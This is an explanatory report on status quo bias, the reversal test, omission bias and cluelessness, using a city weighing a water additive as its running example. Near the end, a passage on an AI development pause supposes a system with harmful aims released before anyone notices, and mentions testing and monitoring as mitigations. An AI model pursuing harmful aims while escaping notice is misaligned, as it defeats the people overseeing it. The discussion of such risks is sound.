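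Someone with the same set of probabilities could follow a rule that does not favour the status quo. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) compares Bewley's preferences with the "justifiable" preferences of Lehrer and Teper, under which one favourable probability in the set is enough to justify an option. At least one probability favours the additive and another favours doing nothing, so the city could justify either. Justifiable preferences rank every pair of options but can be intransitive, while Bewley's are transitive but leave some pairs unranked. Neither kind favours doing nothing without an added assumption of inertia.

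### The reversal test

If the preference for doing nothing is only an assumption, people may hold it out of habit. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found that people in their experiments stuck with the status quo disproportionately often. They also found a substantial bias in university staff's real choices of health and retirement plans.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the reliable service. Any difference in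 how much the customers needed a reliable supply is unlikely to explain such a large difference in their preferences.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If people think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad overall, and that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is the best available. A quantity that can take many values usually has only a few at which a small change either way makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

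Suppose a city's water naturally contains 2 milligrams of a mineral per litre. If officials believe that either adding more or removing some would do harm, they should be able to explain what is special about 2 milligrams.

Evolution can sometimes be a good explanation for why a biological quantity is close to its best value, as in Fisher's model. Bostrom and Ord accept this explanation for the ratio of heart size to body size, but not for the human taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce. They would want to know that the quantity plays the same role now as in the distant past, that the trade-offs have not changed, that evolution had time to find the best value, and that what helped people to reproduce also makes their lives go well.

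Another good explanation is that change itself takes money and effort. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the American one, but switching might not be worth it. Bostrom and Ord also discuss the argument from risk, which is closest to the subject of this report. They accept that leaving things alone can be prudent if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. But uncertainty alone does not justify doing nothing, because the results may also be better than expected.

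People fail the test if they believe that a change in either direction would be bad. An official who has no idea what either change would do passes, because they don't claim this. But an official who says that adding the mineral is bad because its effects are unknown would have to say the same about removing it.

The test also requires a quantity that can be both raised and lowered. A new compound starts at a concentration of zero, so the city cannot lower it. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way of defending the status quo.

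Bostrom and Ord's "double reversal test" considers a status quo that is getting worse. In their example, a poison that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply and can't be removed, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were originally. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would also have been good without the poison, because the result is the same.

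"Status quo" has two meanings in this example. Using the therapy keeps intelligence at its present level, while letting the poison disappear means not intervening. Someone who accepts both choices cannot object to higher intelligence merely because it is a change.

The argument is weaker for an untested additive. Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is medically safe. Suppose instead that the city starts using the additive to offset the damage from corroding pipes, and keeps using it after replacing the pipes. By then the city will have years of experience with it. Its willingness to continue would show that the additive had turned out well, but not that the city should have started using it when the pipes were sound and there was no evidence about its effects.

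### Biases in both directions

Bostrom and Ord describe a related bias, omission bias, as preferring harm from doing nothing to lesser harm from acting. They also report a suggestion that it explains some findings that psychologists had attributed to status quo bias.

The standard example is vaccination. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but might kill some children, then asked how many vaccine deaths they would accept. Most would vaccinate only if the number was well below 10, and this group accepted about 5 on average. Someone who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 is accepting 4 extra deaths per 10,000 children.

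People were even more reluctant to vaccinate if they learned that the vaccine was dangerous only to a certain group of children, whom no available test could identify, even though the overall risk was the same. Learning the same about the disease made no difference. People counted missing information against vaccinating but not against doing nothing. The argument for inaction has the same flaw when ignorance is counted only against the intervention.

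Some people act too readily. Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, examined 286 penalty kicks and found that goalkeepers dived left or right about 94% of the time. The goalkeepers saved a third of the kicks when they stayed in the middle, but only about one in seven when they dived. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still, because everyone expects them to dive.

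This result is less certain than the one on vaccination, since the goalkeepers stayed in the middle for only about 18 kicks. If they did so more often, kickers would also start to aim elsewhere. But it makes sense that the direction of the bias depends on what other people expect. A regulator that newspapers blame for side effects, but never for withholding drugs, is probably too inclined to refuse approval, while a mayor who has to announce something during a water crisis is probably too inclined to act. Both biases are reasons not to treat a strong feeling about the additive as evidence, though neither shows which choice is right.

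Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and this view would support the reluctant parents. Bostrom and Ord leave room for it by discussing only whether the consequences of a change would be good. A city that holds this view would have a reason to refuse the additive even if it knew exactly how much good and harm the additive would do.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Over a long enough period, nobody can foresee the effects of doing nothing either. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and, eventually, which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is then partly a result of the help.

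These effects probably do not cancel out. Suppose there are n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. The average size of their total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units, which would easily outweigh a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit. The chance that helping the old lady makes the world better is therefore not much above one half.

The possibility that helping her leads to a terrible dictator in the 22nd century does not affect the expected value of helping, because it is equally plausible that walking past her would do so. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. She admits that her answer relies on some version of the principle of insufficient reason, but argues that the principle fails only when people apply it without restriction.

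The complex kind arises when there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Its direct benefit is that fewer young children die. But saving them also affects the size of the population, which could be good or bad, and foreign funding of health services might make governments less inclined to provide their own. The arguments on each side are not symmetrical, so giving them equal weight would be arbitrary.

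Like Bewley, Greaves represents this state of mind by a set of probability distributions. She considers three rules for what a person may do when the best option depends on which distribution is used. The table applies these rules, and the two discussed earlier, to an additive whose mean net effect could be anywhere from −23 to +16.

| Rule | Using the additive | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal: an option is permitted unless another is better under every prior | permitted | permitted |
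| Restrictive: an option is permitted only if no other is better under any prior | forbidden | forbidden |
| Supervaluational: the answer is indeterminate when the priors disagree | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Justifiable preferences: one favourable prior is enough | justified | justified |
| Bewley's rule with inertia | rejected | chosen |

Only the rule that assumes a preference for the status quo favours doing nothing. Greaves tentatively prefers the supervaluational rule because it best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. She also takes seriously the possibility that there is nothing to explain, since a rational person might settle on one set of probabilities and act on it. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people are able to make those decisions.

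In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) draws a more radical conclusion from the liberal rule, which philosophers call maximality. He argues that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, so many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend do not follow from reasonable principles of choice. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.) On this view, they may not be justified in ranking the bednet charity above one that grants wishes to sick children, though they would not be justified in ranking it below that charity or below keeping the money either.

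### The argument from unawareness

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument to possibilities that nobody has thought of. According to *CFP*, PhilEvents' call for essays in reply, he argues that our evidence about the long-run consequences of our actions is so coarse that any estimate of them should be severely indeterminate. He concludes that people who care impartially about everyone's good have no justified view about which of two actions does more good.

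Someone who considers all consequences for all time is in a worse position than the city. The city knows that N lies between −100 and 100, but this person has no such limits and no complete list of outcomes. Similarly, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, as thinking that as people discover more of the relevant considerations, the chance that work to make artificial intelligence safe does good will get closer to one half.

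DiGiovanni concludes that the options are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If using the additive and doing nothing were equally good, a payment worth 1 unit would be enough to make the city use the additive. If they are incomparable, the payment changes the range of means from [−23, +16] to [−22, +17], and the city still has no preference. A fee of 1 unit would not settle the question either.

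When acting and doing nothing can't be compared, doing nothing has no advantage. If the case for the additive is indeterminate, so is the case for refusing it, because the expected effect of refusing is the same range with its sign reversed. A city that suspends judgement about the additive is also suspending judgement about whether untreated water is better. This kind of reasoning gives the city no answer, but it still has to supply its residents with either treated or untreated water.

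The argument also applies only to someone who counts all consequences impartially. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified decisions about familiar, local matters without being aware of every possible outcome. City officials who care about residents' health over the next ten years may know just as little about an additive today, but a trial could teach them much of what they don't know, whereas no trial could show what the additive will do to the world over the next thousand years.

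### Replies from 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument in August 2026. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay about third options and mixtures of options, and Magnus Vinding, one of the two runners-up, appealed to degrees of justification. According to *Results*, the essays did not significantly change the minds of the judges, who were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since two of the three judges were defending their own conclusions.

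Another essay, *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, criticizes DiGiovanni for calling one option better only if it wins in every scenario, and recommends instead choosing the option whose worst case is less bad. The criticism makes DiGiovanni's standard sound stricter than it is. As *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* describes it, one option is better if we have reason to think that an ideal evaluator, who could add up all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value. An option could meet that standard and still lose in some scenarios.

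The proposal applies maximin to the outcomes themselves, as in the earlier example of a disease outbreak, so it does not automatically favour doing nothing. For example, if a patient's worst case is a long and painful hospital stay with treatment and death without it, the patient should take the treatment.

The essay then applies the method to DiGiovanni's own example, a pause in the development of artificial intelligence. If development continues, the worst case is that a company builds and releases a system with harmful aims before anyone notices. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones may carry on and release such a system. The responsible developers may also keep working in private and release everything at once when the pause ends, leaving less time to respond. The essay treats the two worst cases as equally severe, so continuing and pausing tie.

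The essay then asks how far people could reduce each worst case. If development continued, they could test and monitor systems and release them in stages. During a pause, they could develop safety tools and agree on rules. The essay accepts that this list of actions, though useful, does not break the tie. It also accepts that the worst case is only the worst anyone has imagined, so the comparison is vulnerable to the problem DiGiovanni raised.

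The example also shows how unclear "doing nothing" can be. A company that pauses is doing less, but a government that imposes a pause is making a major intervention, and leaving things alone would allow rapid change to continue. Under a rule that favours inaction, the company should pause, but the government should not impose the same pause.

A more practical reply is that agents who act on their best guesses do better than agents who treat options as incomparable. dan.pandori (2026) set out to test this by simulation in *The Learning Trap*. The reply depends on whether the guesses contain any information. They often do in local matters, where people can see how earlier guesses turned out, but DiGiovanni denies that they do for effects on the whole future.

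In *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a commenter asks why learning should not at least be better justified than doing nothing. DiGiovanni answers that learning has side effects too. Someone who spends an evening studying interventions may later attempt one that is worse than what they would otherwise have done. The commenter agrees that this can happen, and that new information can widen a range of probabilities, as in dilation. But people learn successfully in many other areas despite similar risks, and the commenter sees no reason for impartial attempts to do good to be so different. The commenter adds that "doing nothing" is itself doing something, with a relatively small direct effect on the surroundings. That small direct effect may make doing nothing a modest option, but cluelessness is about indirect effects, which may be as large for doing nothing as for anything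 else.

### When the default is justified

Some kinds of knowledge justify a presumption against an intervention, though ignorance about it does not. The most important kind is knowing that the present state is good and likely to stay that way. Okun's first two assumptions require this, and Bostrom and Ord accept that it holds for the size of the human heart. A city whose residents have stayed healthy while drinking the same water for generations has a reason to refuse a new compound, and that reason is much weaker in a city with a persistent, unexplained illness.

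A default can also reflect what other people know. *On Deciding When to Decide* (Gilboa and Wang, 2017) gives the example of an employee who does not know how much to pay into a pension. If a benevolent administrator has set the default to what most people choose, the employee may do well to accept it. But if everybody accepts defaults for this reason, they may all be copying an early mistake. The city should therefore ask why its water does not already contain the additive. The absence is evidence against adding it if engineers once considered the additive and rejected it, but not if the additive is new and nobody has considered it before.

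The cost of change can justify the default even when the city has no view about the additive's effects. Under the symmetric prior, the expected benefits and harms cancel out, so any known cost, such as the dosing equipment, makes using the additive worse than doing nothing. Reviewing proposals also takes officials' time. A city that receives hundreds of untested proposals a year cannot investigate them all, and it can reasonably refuse those for which nobody offers any evidence. This is Bewley's point about simplicity, and it supports keeping the default only until someone makes a good argument for change.

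These reasons do not all support the same default. Suppose the additive has been in the water for thirty years and nobody has studied it. The cost of change now favours keeping it, as does any expert judgement behind the original decision. The argument from generations of safe experience is weaker, because that experience was with untreated water, and a city that thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it may have a reason to stop. Before relying on a default, the city has to decide whether that default is the current situation or the one that would exist if it had never intervened.
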